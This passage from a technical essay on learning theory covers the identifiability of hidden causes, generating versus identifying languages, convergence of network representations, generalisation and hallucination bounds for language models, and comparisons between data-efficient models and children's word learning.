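Data that change over time can reveal which causes are real. Suppose two bell-curve signals both have a variance of 1 in the morning, and only the first changes in the afternoon, to a variance of 4. The rotated pair, t₁ and t₂, is independent in the morning but has a correlation of −0.6 in the afternoon. A learner that requires independence at both times can therefore reject the rotation. Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, that a 2016 method using changes over time was his group's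 first with a proof that it recovers the causes after nonlinear mixing.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) extended the idea to other side information. The learner observes an extra variable u with each example, such as the time or a class label. *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable* (2021) states the main assumption, that the hidden factors are independent once u is known. Their distributions must also change with u in enough different ways. If u is a label that somebody supplied, the method is no longer fully unsupervised.

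Another approach restricts how the causes affect the measurements. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* assumes that each cause influences only some of the measurements, and that those subsets differ enough from cause to cause. A rotated mixture of two causes would generally influence more measurements than either cause alone, so the learner has a reason to reject it.

These theorems have explicit goals and guarantees but, like the pretraining theorem, rely on assumptions about factors that nobody observes. Many factors that people care about aren't independent. For example, borrowers with more education tend to have higher incomes, so a method that requires independent factors can't return both education and income as factors.

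The training objective can also reduce the ambiguity. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from weighted sums of its internal features. In 2021, Geoffrey Roeder and others showed that if two such models give identical probabilities, and the data are varied enough, their features differ only by a linear transformation. Linear transformations are a much narrower class than the arbitrary functions in the ICA theorem, but they still include every rotation.

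Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied what determines the weights a simple linear network learns when it reconstructs its input and different weights fit the data equally well. The earlier network, with one weight a in its first layer and b in its second, illustrates their result. If ab has to equal 4, the weights could be 2 and 2, or 4 and 1. Gradient descent with very small steps never changes a² − b², so the starting weights determine where it ends. Starting from equal weights leads to 2 and 2, while starting with a² − b² = 15 leads to 4 and 1. More data can't change this, because both networks make the same predictions. Adding a penalty on the squares of the weights favors 2 and 2, since 2² + 2² is less than 4² + 1². Shi and colleagues proved that a similar penalty removes the dependence on starting weights in their network, apart from rotations.

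### Generating a language without identifying it

Learners that only have to produce new examples don't need to choose between such solutions, because the rotated causes generate exactly the same pictures as the real ones. Theorists have studied how producing examples differs from identifying their source, using a simplified setting in which a language is a set of strings.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked when a learner could identify a language from examples alone. The learner has a list of candidate languages, and an adversary picks one as the true language. The adversary can reveal that language's strings in any order but must eventually reveal each one. After every string, the learner names a candidate, and it succeeds if from some point on it always names the true language.

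Gold proved that for some very simple lists of candidate languages, no learner can always identify the true one. Let integers stand for strings, and let the candidates be "0 and above", "−1 and above", "−2 and above" and so on, together with "all integers". An adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "0 and above". It then reveals −1 and continues with higher numbers until the learner names "−1 and above", and so on. If the learner never names the current candidate, the adversary keeps revealing numbers from it, so that candidate is the true language and the learner has failed to identify it. If the learner names each candidate in turn, the adversary eventually reveals every integer, so the true language is "all integers", but the learner never settles on it.

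Generating new strings from the same languages is easy. Every candidate contains all the positive integers, so the learner can output any positive integer it hasn't seen.

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg, who had also proved the clustering theorem, and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that generation is possible in the limit for any list of infinite languages. At each step, their learner looks at a longer initial part of the list and does the following:

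1. Cross out every candidate that lacks a string seen so far.
2. Of the rest, keep only those contained in every remaining candidate above them.
3. Output a new string from the last candidate kept.

Only finitely many candidates come before the true language. Those missing even one of its strings eventually drop out, and the others contain the whole language, so the learner keeps the true language from then on. Any candidate it keeps further down the list must lie inside the true language, so every string the learner outputs is valid. But the learner can never determine when it has reached this stage.

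This guarantees only that the learner will eventually succeed, with no useful limit on how many examples it needs. It also assumes that the examples contain no errors. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports that when the errors never end, a learner can succeed on every such list only if the fraction of wrong strings shrinks to zero. Some share of web text will probably always be wrong, and the general guarantee fails even if that share stays at 1%.

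### Validity and breadth

A learner can also avoid mistakes by being very narrow. If the true language is "all integers", a learner that outputs only positive integers never makes an error but misses every negative one. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) points out that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner may have the same problem, because it keeps moving to smaller candidate languages. The paper compares invalid strings to a language model's hallucinations, and narrow output to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output.

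*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) shows how much of a language a learner can cover while its output remains valid. With the strings of the language listed in a fixed order, coverage is the fraction of a long initial stretch that the learner produces. If the adversary reveals the whole language, the learner can guarantee half of it in the long run, but no more. Half is a natural limit because the adversary and the learner take turns, and a string the adversary has already revealed is no longer new. If the adversary reveals only 60% of the language, the limit falls to 30%.

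By this measure, caution barely reduces breadth. But *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that good average coverage can hide large gaps. For some lists, every learner that eventually avoids errors must leave arbitrarily long stretches of the language almost uncovered. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives a collection of languages for which allowing any amount of hallucination doesn't increase the breadth a learner can guarantee.

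These theorems help explain how a program could write valid sentences without identifying the rules that produced its training text. They don't show that language models work this way. The learner in the proof has a list of candidate languages that includes the true one, and it can check whether a given string belongs to each candidate. A language model has no such list, and its training adjusts probabilities instead of ruling out candidates.

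### No free lunch

The list of candidates is a strong inductive bias. If every set of strings were a candidate, the strings seen so far would give no information about the rest. The no-free-lunch theorem is a similar result for supervised learning. Suppose the bank has four applicants, knows whether three of them repaid, and has to predict whether the fourth will. There are 16 possible combinations of outcomes. Any results for the first three fit exactly two of these, one in which the fourth applicant repays and one in which the fourth defaults. Averaged over all 16 combinations, every prediction rule is therefore right half the time.

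The same holds without labels. Averaged over all strings of 0s and 1s, no method predicts the next symbol better than a coin toss. People therefore often cite the theorem as evidence that every kind of problem needs a learner designed for it.

Micah Goldblum and others replied in 2023 that real data are nothing like a random choice from all possible data. For example, we could compress the earlier weather record, with 100 wet days in 1,000, by more than 500 bits, but fewer than one in 2^500 of all possible 1,000-day records can be compressed that much. Goldblum and others also found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that even untrained language models tended to generate simple sequences. They argued that real data tend to be simple and neural networks are biased towards simplicity, so one method could work well on many kinds of problem.

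This is a convincing reply to the claim that general learning is impossible. An average over all possible datasets is irrelevant if nearly all of them look like noise and the ones we meet don't. But a preference for simplicity may not settle the choice between two simple descriptions. Converting brightness and size into their rotated mixtures takes only a few lines of code, so a learner that favours short programs would prefer one pair only slightly, and which pair it preferred could depend on the programming language.

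### Evidence that networks converge

Separately trained networks might still learn similar structure if they share a useful bias. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason it gives is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. It also predicts that larger networks will come closer to the best representation and have a stronger bias towards simple ones.

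Huh and colleagues' proof applies to an idealised world where each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and each picture or sentence comes from only one event. In this world, pictures occur together as often as the corresponding sentences do. The proof covers contrastive learners that set the similarity of two observations to the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than by chance, plus a constant. If lions and grass appear together three times as often as chance, that logarithm is about 1.1 for both the pictures and the sentences. Learners trained on either kind of data therefore end up with the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. For example, "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to show in a picture.

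"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests its hypothesis by comparing nearest neighbours in image and language models. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, an image model finds the ten most similar pictures in the set, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the fraction of neighbours that match. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or about 1.6 matches out of ten, compared with 0.1 matches by chance. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more downstream tasks also had representations more similar to each other.

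*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the evidence for the hypothesis depends on how similarity between models is measured. Some studies use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' similarities between all pairs of items. Larger models can get higher CKA scores by chance because they represent each item with more numbers. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could score highly by chance, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

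To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the best score many times. They measured how far the real score exceeded the scores that shuffling typically produced. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for matching neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

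That conclusion may be too strong. Shi and colleagues found that the correction can hide a trend. This is because the chance level of CKA rises with model size in some layers, which are not necessarily the layers that match best. In one family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward trend of −0.85. When they compared layers chosen in advance, the trend kept its original direction. They consider global convergence an open question.

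*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that agreement does extend beyond local neighbourhoods. It compared models by the shortest network of links connecting all the items, and found that these networks shared more links as models got larger, although exact distances matched much less closely. But about 88% of the shared links that Shi and colleagues examined joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little evidence about the overall arrangement.

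### How fine the agreement is

The number of items also matters. With only 1,024 pictures, a picture of a car may have few other vehicles near it, so two models can agree on its closest matches simply because there are no better ones. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items.

| Neighbours compared | Agreement with 1,024 items | Agreement with 15 million items |
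| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

With more items to choose from, an image model may pick cars photographed in the same pose, while a language model picks captions about the same make of car. Agreement stayed roughly constant when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of items. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to a point.

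Some drop is unsurprising, because the ten nearest neighbours are much closer together in a larger collection, which makes the test harder. But pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. This is good evidence that images and text lead to different fine structure, at least in the models Koepke and colleagues compared.

Even the agreement on broad categories doesn't prove that the data alone determined them. Models often have similar designs and training data, and Huh and colleagues note that developers may favour systems that resemble human thinking. A perfect match on any of these measures also wouldn't identify the hidden causes, because rotating a representation doesn't change the distances between items. A model that stored two real causes separately would match perfectly with one that stored only rotated mixtures of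 them.

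## Whether theory explains why very large models generalise

Training data can fail to determine how a network behaves on new cases, just as it can fail to determine its internal structure. Many settings of a large network's parameters fit the training examples perfectly, and some of them give wrong answers on everything else. A theory of generalisation has to explain why training usually finds a setting that also works on new cases.

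### Networks that can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained the networks again with the same settings.

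| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All three networks fitted the true labels perfectly and the random labels almost as well, although the random labels had no pattern to learn. Training on random labels took at most a few times longer. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

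This is a serious problem for bounds based on what a class of functions could fit, such as the finite-class bound and those that use the VC dimension. They depend on the class and the number of examples, which were the same in both runs, so they set the same limit on the gap between training and test accuracy for both. Inception's test accuracy was 14 percentage points below its training accuracy with true labels and 90 points below with random ones, so that limit has to be at least 90 points.

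*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that training cannot be limited to simple functions, because the networks would then have been unable to fit the random labels. This rules out one possible defence of the theory, that the class of functions that matters is much smaller than it looks. Explicit penalties on complexity don't explain why the networks generalise either. Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with randomly cropped training images and a penalty on large weights, and still 85.75% with neither.

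### Preferring simple functions without excluding others

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replied that a learner can fit noise and still prefer simple explanations. Suppose we fit a curve with powers of x up to x^150 and add a penalty of 2^j·w² for a coefficient w on x^j. The penalty for a coefficient of 1 is then 2 on x and 1,024 on x^10. If the points lie on a line, the perfect fit with the smallest total penalty is close to that line. If the points are random, the curve still passes through them by using the heavily penalised powers. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard limit on what the learner can represent.

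Wilson also repeated a version of the CIFAR-10 experiment with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method. It too fitted partly random labels perfectly, and its test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels rose, so the puzzle is not specific to neural networks.

According to Wilson, the theory that covers these cases is decades old. The finite-class bound shares the permitted failure probability δ equally among all the functions, but we can share it unequally. Before seeing the data, give each function h a weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1, and allow that function a failure probability of δ·P(h). The same proof then gives, for a loss that varies within a range Δ,

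test(h) ≤ train(h) + Δ·√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The number of functions no longer matters, only the weight of the one that training finds. If shorter descriptions get more weight, as in Solomonoff's prior, a function with a C-bit description has

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C·ln 2 + 2·ln C

We train a network by any method, compress it, and compute this compression bound from the compressed network's file size and training error. A bound is non-vacuous if it guarantees a better result than random guessing.

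CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Inception takes about 53 million bits when stored at 32 bits per parameter, which makes the square root 19. The bound is then useless, because an error rate can't exceed 1. If someone compressed a network to 4,000 bits and it still misclassified only 5% of the training images, the square root would be 0.17 with δ = 0.05, and the network's error on new images would be at most about 22%. If the labels are random, listing all 50,000 choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, so no network that reproduces them all can have a much shorter description. The square root is then at least about 1.07, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee, since learning random labels doesn't help a network predict new ones.

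Real networks can achieve results like the one in the example. Wilson cites a 2022 paper in which Sanae Lotfi and others guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a whole distribution Q of good functions, and replace ln(1/P(h)) with KL(Q‖P). If a parameter works equally well anywhere within an eighth of its range, it adds only about 3 bits to the KL term. This is one reason to expect flat solutions to generalise.

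These bounds do separate true labels from random ones, so Wilson is right that the experiment didn't refute every older theory. But they don't explain why a network is compressible. Wilson's explanation is that flat, compressible solutions fill much more of the parameter space than bad ones do, and that the difference grows with the size of the network. Some direct evidence for this came in 2022, when Ping-yeh Chiang and others drew parameters at random until they found networks with low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained in the usual way. The same idea could explain double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. Once many solutions fit the data perfectly, adding parameters makes the flat ones easier to find.

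Wilson still considers it an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias toward simple solutions. He also says people don't fully understand why neural networks are so good at learning useful features, or why language models can learn new tasks from examples in a prompt.

### Bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous generalisation bounds for language models (*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2023). They treated whole documents as the independent examples and mixed a small uniform probability into every prediction to limit the worst possible loss.

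To make the models compressible, the researchers started from random weights that a short seed can reproduce and allowed only changes that a small set of numbers can describe. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, this guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The model's measured loss on held-out text was 10.53, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The same model trained normally had a measured loss of 4.35, but its bound was 70.76, which is meaningless because random guessing does better. The meaningful guarantee therefore did not cover the model that people would want to use. Bounds for versions with up to 849 million parameters were slightly better, at 11.95 to 12.10 bits.

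Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, got much better results by counting tokens instead of documents as examples. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but the difference between a token's loss and its expected loss, given the text before it, averages zero at every step. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to such sequences, therefore gives a bound. Because there are far more tokens than documents, the models needed much less compression, and rounding the parameters of ordinary published models was enough.

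| Model | Parameters | Guaranteed loss, bits per token | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 6.1 to 6.4 | 14.97 |

The bound for the 70-billion-parameter model is worse mainly because its file is larger. At 2 bits per parameter, the file takes up 140 billion bits. Over the 1.2 trillion tokens in the calculation, the square-root term in the bound is 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the smaller model. If the loss can vary by 18 bits, the penalty is 3.6 bits for the larger model and 1.1 bits for the smaller one. The larger model had a lower training loss, so these bounds can rank models in the wrong order.

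The token-level guarantee is also limited to passages already in the data. It bounds the average loss if we drew a new next token for each of those passages, not the loss on new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity they bound is still informative, because an estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. But that correlation comes from only four sizes of GPT-2, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate with accuracy across them.

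### Why the gap shrinks as models grow

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models that had read about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. Apart from a negligible term, their bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is

gap ≤ C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + q

V is the vocabulary size, and C is the model's compressed size per training token, in nats (natural-log units). Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token, and q is the loss added by rounding the parameters.

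With 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is 3·0.693/20, or about 0.10. For a vocabulary of 50,000, and with Σ and q both about 0.1, the four terms are 1.1, 0.03, 0.46 and 0.1, so the gap is at most about 1.7 nats, or 1.8 with Finzi and colleagues' rounding. A typical training loss is about 2 nats, so the loss is guaranteed to be under 4 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing.

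Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on the Pythia models, whose training data and checkpoints are public. As the models grew, Σ and q fell, but the two largest terms stayed the same because the ratio of parameters to tokens was fixed. To argue that those terms shrink too, they estimated a model's information content from the area between its loss curve and its final loss, later used as the simple estimate of epiplexity. This area grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. If parameters and data both increase a hundredfold, the information increases only about tenfold, so C falls to about a tenth.

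This suggests a reason why very large models don't overfit more, but it relies on the measured shape of the loss curve, which Finzi and colleagues acknowledge they haven't explained. In effect, they explain part of generalisation using the scaling laws, which also lack a full explanation.

Someone who only wants to know how well a model does on new text can test it on held-out documents. With 10,000 documents and losses within a range of 18 bits, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within about 0.22 bits of the measured one. Compression bounds are worth computing mainly because they show how much of a model's success its compressibility can explain. When a model reads each document only once, the training loss is also a fair test, if the program records each document's loss before updating the parameters on it. The harder question is then why the loss gets so low.

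One newer attempt counts a model's active features instead of its parameters. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports upper bounds on loss of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B. Both are non-vacuous because they are below the losses from random guessing, 15.62 and 17.97, but they are far above the models' measured losses of 7.37 and 6.43. With a calibration sample of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11, which is vacuous.

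### Reasoning and further training

All of these language-model bounds concern next-token prediction on text from the same source as the training data. Log loss can get worse when a model becomes more useful as an assistant. The bound for the chat version of LLaMA2-7B is 4.54 bits, compared with 4.28 for the original, because training on dialogue made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

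Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved bounds for a later stage of training, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. They kept the pretrained model fixed and counted only the bits needed to describe the change to it. They first trained a teacher model without tight limits, then trained a student to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers.

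Suppose the change takes 100 bits and the model makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 training problems. With 95% confidence, its accuracy on new problems is then at most 8 percentage points below its average on those attempts. In experiments on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

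These bounds are much tighter and concern tasks that people care about. But they hold only if the new problems come from the same source as the training problems and the pretrained model doesn't depend on those problems. The bounds also count only the information added after pretraining. If a 100-bit change is enough to make a model good at mathematics, pretraining must already have supplied most of the ability, and the theorem doesn't explain how.

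### False statements and facts seen once

A theory can also be useful by predicting failures. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining can lead a model to generate false statements even if its training data contain none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Let E be the number of plausible false statements and T the number of true ones. The classifier labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. We test it on an equal mix of statements from the training distribution and random false ones. It can make two kinds of mistake:

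- It accepts a false statement. Each accepted statement has a probability above 1/E, so the fraction of false statements accepted is at most the total probability that the model gives them.
- It rejects a true statement. A calibrated model generates rejected statements as often as they occur in the data. True ones can account for at most T/E of that probability, because each has at most 1/E, so the rest goes to false statements.

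Adding the two gives

rate of false statements ≥ 2·(classifier's error rate) − T/E − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Log loss pushes δ towards zero, because if δ isn't zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier can judge a claim about a person who isn't in the data. The share of birthdays that occur exactly once in the training set estimates how often such people come up, because it is the chance that a person whose birthday is removed at random appears nowhere else in the set. If that share is 20%, about 20% of new questions will concern people the model has never seen. The false answers are therefore mainly about the unseen people, and the model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once.

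For N training examples and a share s of facts seen once, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%,

rate of false statements ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. With s = 0.20, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the rate is at least 18.9%. With a million examples, the lower bound is only 7.7%. The bound can't be much higher than 18.9%, because an efficient algorithm achieves a rate of at most about 20%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) used a similar argument for an earlier version of the theorem, with an algorithm that memorises the facts it has seen and picks at random among those it hasn't.

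This is an unusually specific prediction, but it is hard to test on a real model. The theorem assumes that each fact is written in only one way, but web pages state the same birthday in many ways, so it is difficult to count the facts seen once. The theorem also covers only errors caused by missing facts, and a weak model can make other mistakes. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1.

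### Why models still guess after further training

A model can avoid false answers by replying "I don't know", but it is then no longer calibrated in the theorem's sense. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. They argue that it persists in finished products largely because of how people grade models. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model that is 30% sure of a date gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses 9 points, the same guess loses 6 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

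Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t and a matching penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is the 9 points in the example, and answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be correct.

The theorem explains why models that learn from finite data will meet questions they can't answer. But its lower bound is little help in predicting how often a finished product will guess on those questions, because later training can change a model's calibration. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

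The argument about grading doesn't predict a rate either. It shows that most popular benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much their scores influence the way any one developer trains a model.

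## Whether current systems learn as generally as people do

Most of the theory so far concerns neural networks that learn from text by gradient descent. Even if complete, it would be a theory of general learning only if these networks can learn about as wide a range of things as people can. Whether people learn the same way is a separate question. Some researchers think the brain also relies on one simple, general method.

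### One learning method or many inborn ones

Jacob Cannell argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay, that evolution supplied a learning method, a reward system, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits, and that the brain learns everything else. The older rival view, evolved modularity, is that natural selection built many mechanisms, each specialised for a particular problem.

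The best-known experiments supporting the idea of a single learning method used ferrets. In the 1980s Mriganka Sur's group began operating on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In a 2000 study, the group rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. Using the normal side, the ferrets learned to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light. When a light then reached only the rewired side, they usually went to the spout for light.

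This is good evidence that the cortex is flexible, but the ferrets saw less detail through the rewired side, and its map of angles was less orderly than a normal one. Inborn structure therefore still affected how well the cortex learned to process vision.

A commenter on *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* objected that specialised brain regions are in mostly the same places in different people, and that damage to one can cause a lasting, specific disability such as face blindness. Learning could explain the shared layout if everyone's senses connect to the same places in the brain. But the commenter also noted that many mammals can do complex things at birth, and a foal that walks within hours has had little time to learn how.

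Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a middle position from Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a subsystem that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that sets its goals and rewards. If he is right, a theory of how networks learn could explain much of the brain but not what directs its learning.

It is also uncertain whether the learning part works like gradient descent. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the slope for every parameter, and it is commonly believed that the brain could not use it. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* rejects this belief and points to several proposals for how the brain might. These proposals show only that neurons could use backpropagation.

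### How many words a child hears

*Baby Scale* (2026) estimates that children receive between 10 million and 100 million words during early development, while modern language models often train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion, which is 10,000 to 1 million times as many. Frank (2026) estimates in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that a child receives 100,000 to 1 million words a month. At the faster rate, a child would need more than 800,000 years to hear 10 trillion words.

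*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats such comparisons as rough illustrations, because web text is unlike speech to a child, and children also see, move and interact with people. Yann LeCun has often argued that vision alone gives children enough data to close the gap. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, the child has received about 115 trillion bytes. Ten trillion words of text take up about 60 trillion bytes.

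But raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. In the epiplexity experiments, over 99% of the information in small photographs was random detail. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently without any visual data, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words.

Evolution is a more serious objection, since a newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of selection. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes up about 1.1 trillion bits, so evolution can't have stored anything like the contents of a large model in the genome. It could still have supplied a very good inductive bias, which may take few bits to describe and greatly reduce the data needed for learning.

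### Models that train on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a human-sized amount of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the two main English tracks. Models may train on the text more than once, but the total number of words, including repeats, can't exceed ten times the limit.

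*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the public scores for the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. The leading entry, developed by an autonomous AI research system, averaged 42.25 across nine measures. The table gives the range of scores on three of the tests for that entry and nine others near the top.

| Test | Scores | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
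| Choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair (BLiMP) | 67.1 to 73.1 | 50 |
| Tracking where objects are after several moves | 16.6 to 29.4 | 20, with five options as in 2025 |
| Physical common sense | 36.1 to 40.7 | 37.5 |

These models had learned a fair amount of grammar but almost no physical common sense. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews earlier rounds and related studies, and reports a best grammar score of 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with about 90% for individual adults. The first two rounds set no limit on repeats, which may partly explain why those scores are higher than this year's.

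Models do much worse on constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples. For example, to turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" rather than the first verb, "is". A small model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of such constructions and was barely above chance at forming questions. Children reach adult-like syntax by about age five, after roughly 50 million words.

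Bazin and colleagues also found that training language models on speech to children gave no consistent advantage over training them on Wikipedia. They infer that children and language models learn differently, but not that children must have an inborn grammar. The models' failures rule out only the learning methods researchers have tried.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic limitation, which is that the models had too little training data to learn new tasks reliably from examples in a prompt. Earlier research found that the mechanism for learning from such examples forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, far more than a child hears.

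### Why children speed up

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank measured this change with reports from parents about 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child of age t says a particular word are

odds = c·t^κ

where c depends on the child and the word. If κ is 1, each word of experience counts equally at every age, and if κ is higher, later experience counts for more.

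Suppose the odds that a child says a word are 1 to 1,000 at 12 months. If κ is 1, the odds double by 24 months, and the chance that the child says the word is 0.2%. If κ is 11, the odds rise by a factor of 2^11, or 2,048, and the chance is 67%. The average κ in the five groups of children was between 10.6 and 13.3. A comparable measure was about 1 for small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children.

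The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, because children have to pronounce a word while a model only has to predict it. Some of the acceleration must come from better control of speech. Children's memory and processing speed also improve with age, and children use the words they know to work out new ones. Frank's data can't separate these causes, but they make it doubtful that a scaling law for language models also applies to children.

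### Getting more from the same text

AI developers want data efficiency because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines repeated passes over the same text, stronger penalties on complexity, larger models and averaging across models. This combination matched an ordinary training method while using 5.17 times less data.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took the idea of averaging further, citing Solomonoff induction as their motivation. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on the same 100 million tokens for hundreds of passes and saved copies along the way. Each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before. They then averaged the copies' predictions, using weights chosen on held-out text in place of Solomonoff's weights. The averaged predictions were as good as those from ordinary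 training on about 12.9 times as much text.

Another approach is to have a model rewrite the text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) improved data efficiency by a factor of 1.8 by inserting generated explanations into 200 million tokens of web text. But the model that wrote the explanations had trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the benefit may come from that data.

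Even if the 12.9-fold saving held at full scale, it would only reduce a 10,000-fold gap to about 800-fold. It also required up to 960 passes over the same data, and no child hears all their language input repeated that many times. But the gain came from changes to the training method alone, so at least part of the gap comes from how developers train models today rather than from a fixed limit of neural networks.

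### Sutskever's claim

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*). He said a model could pass hard tests but then introduce a second bug while fixing the first, and bring back the first while fixing the second. He added that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and doesn't make such mistakes.

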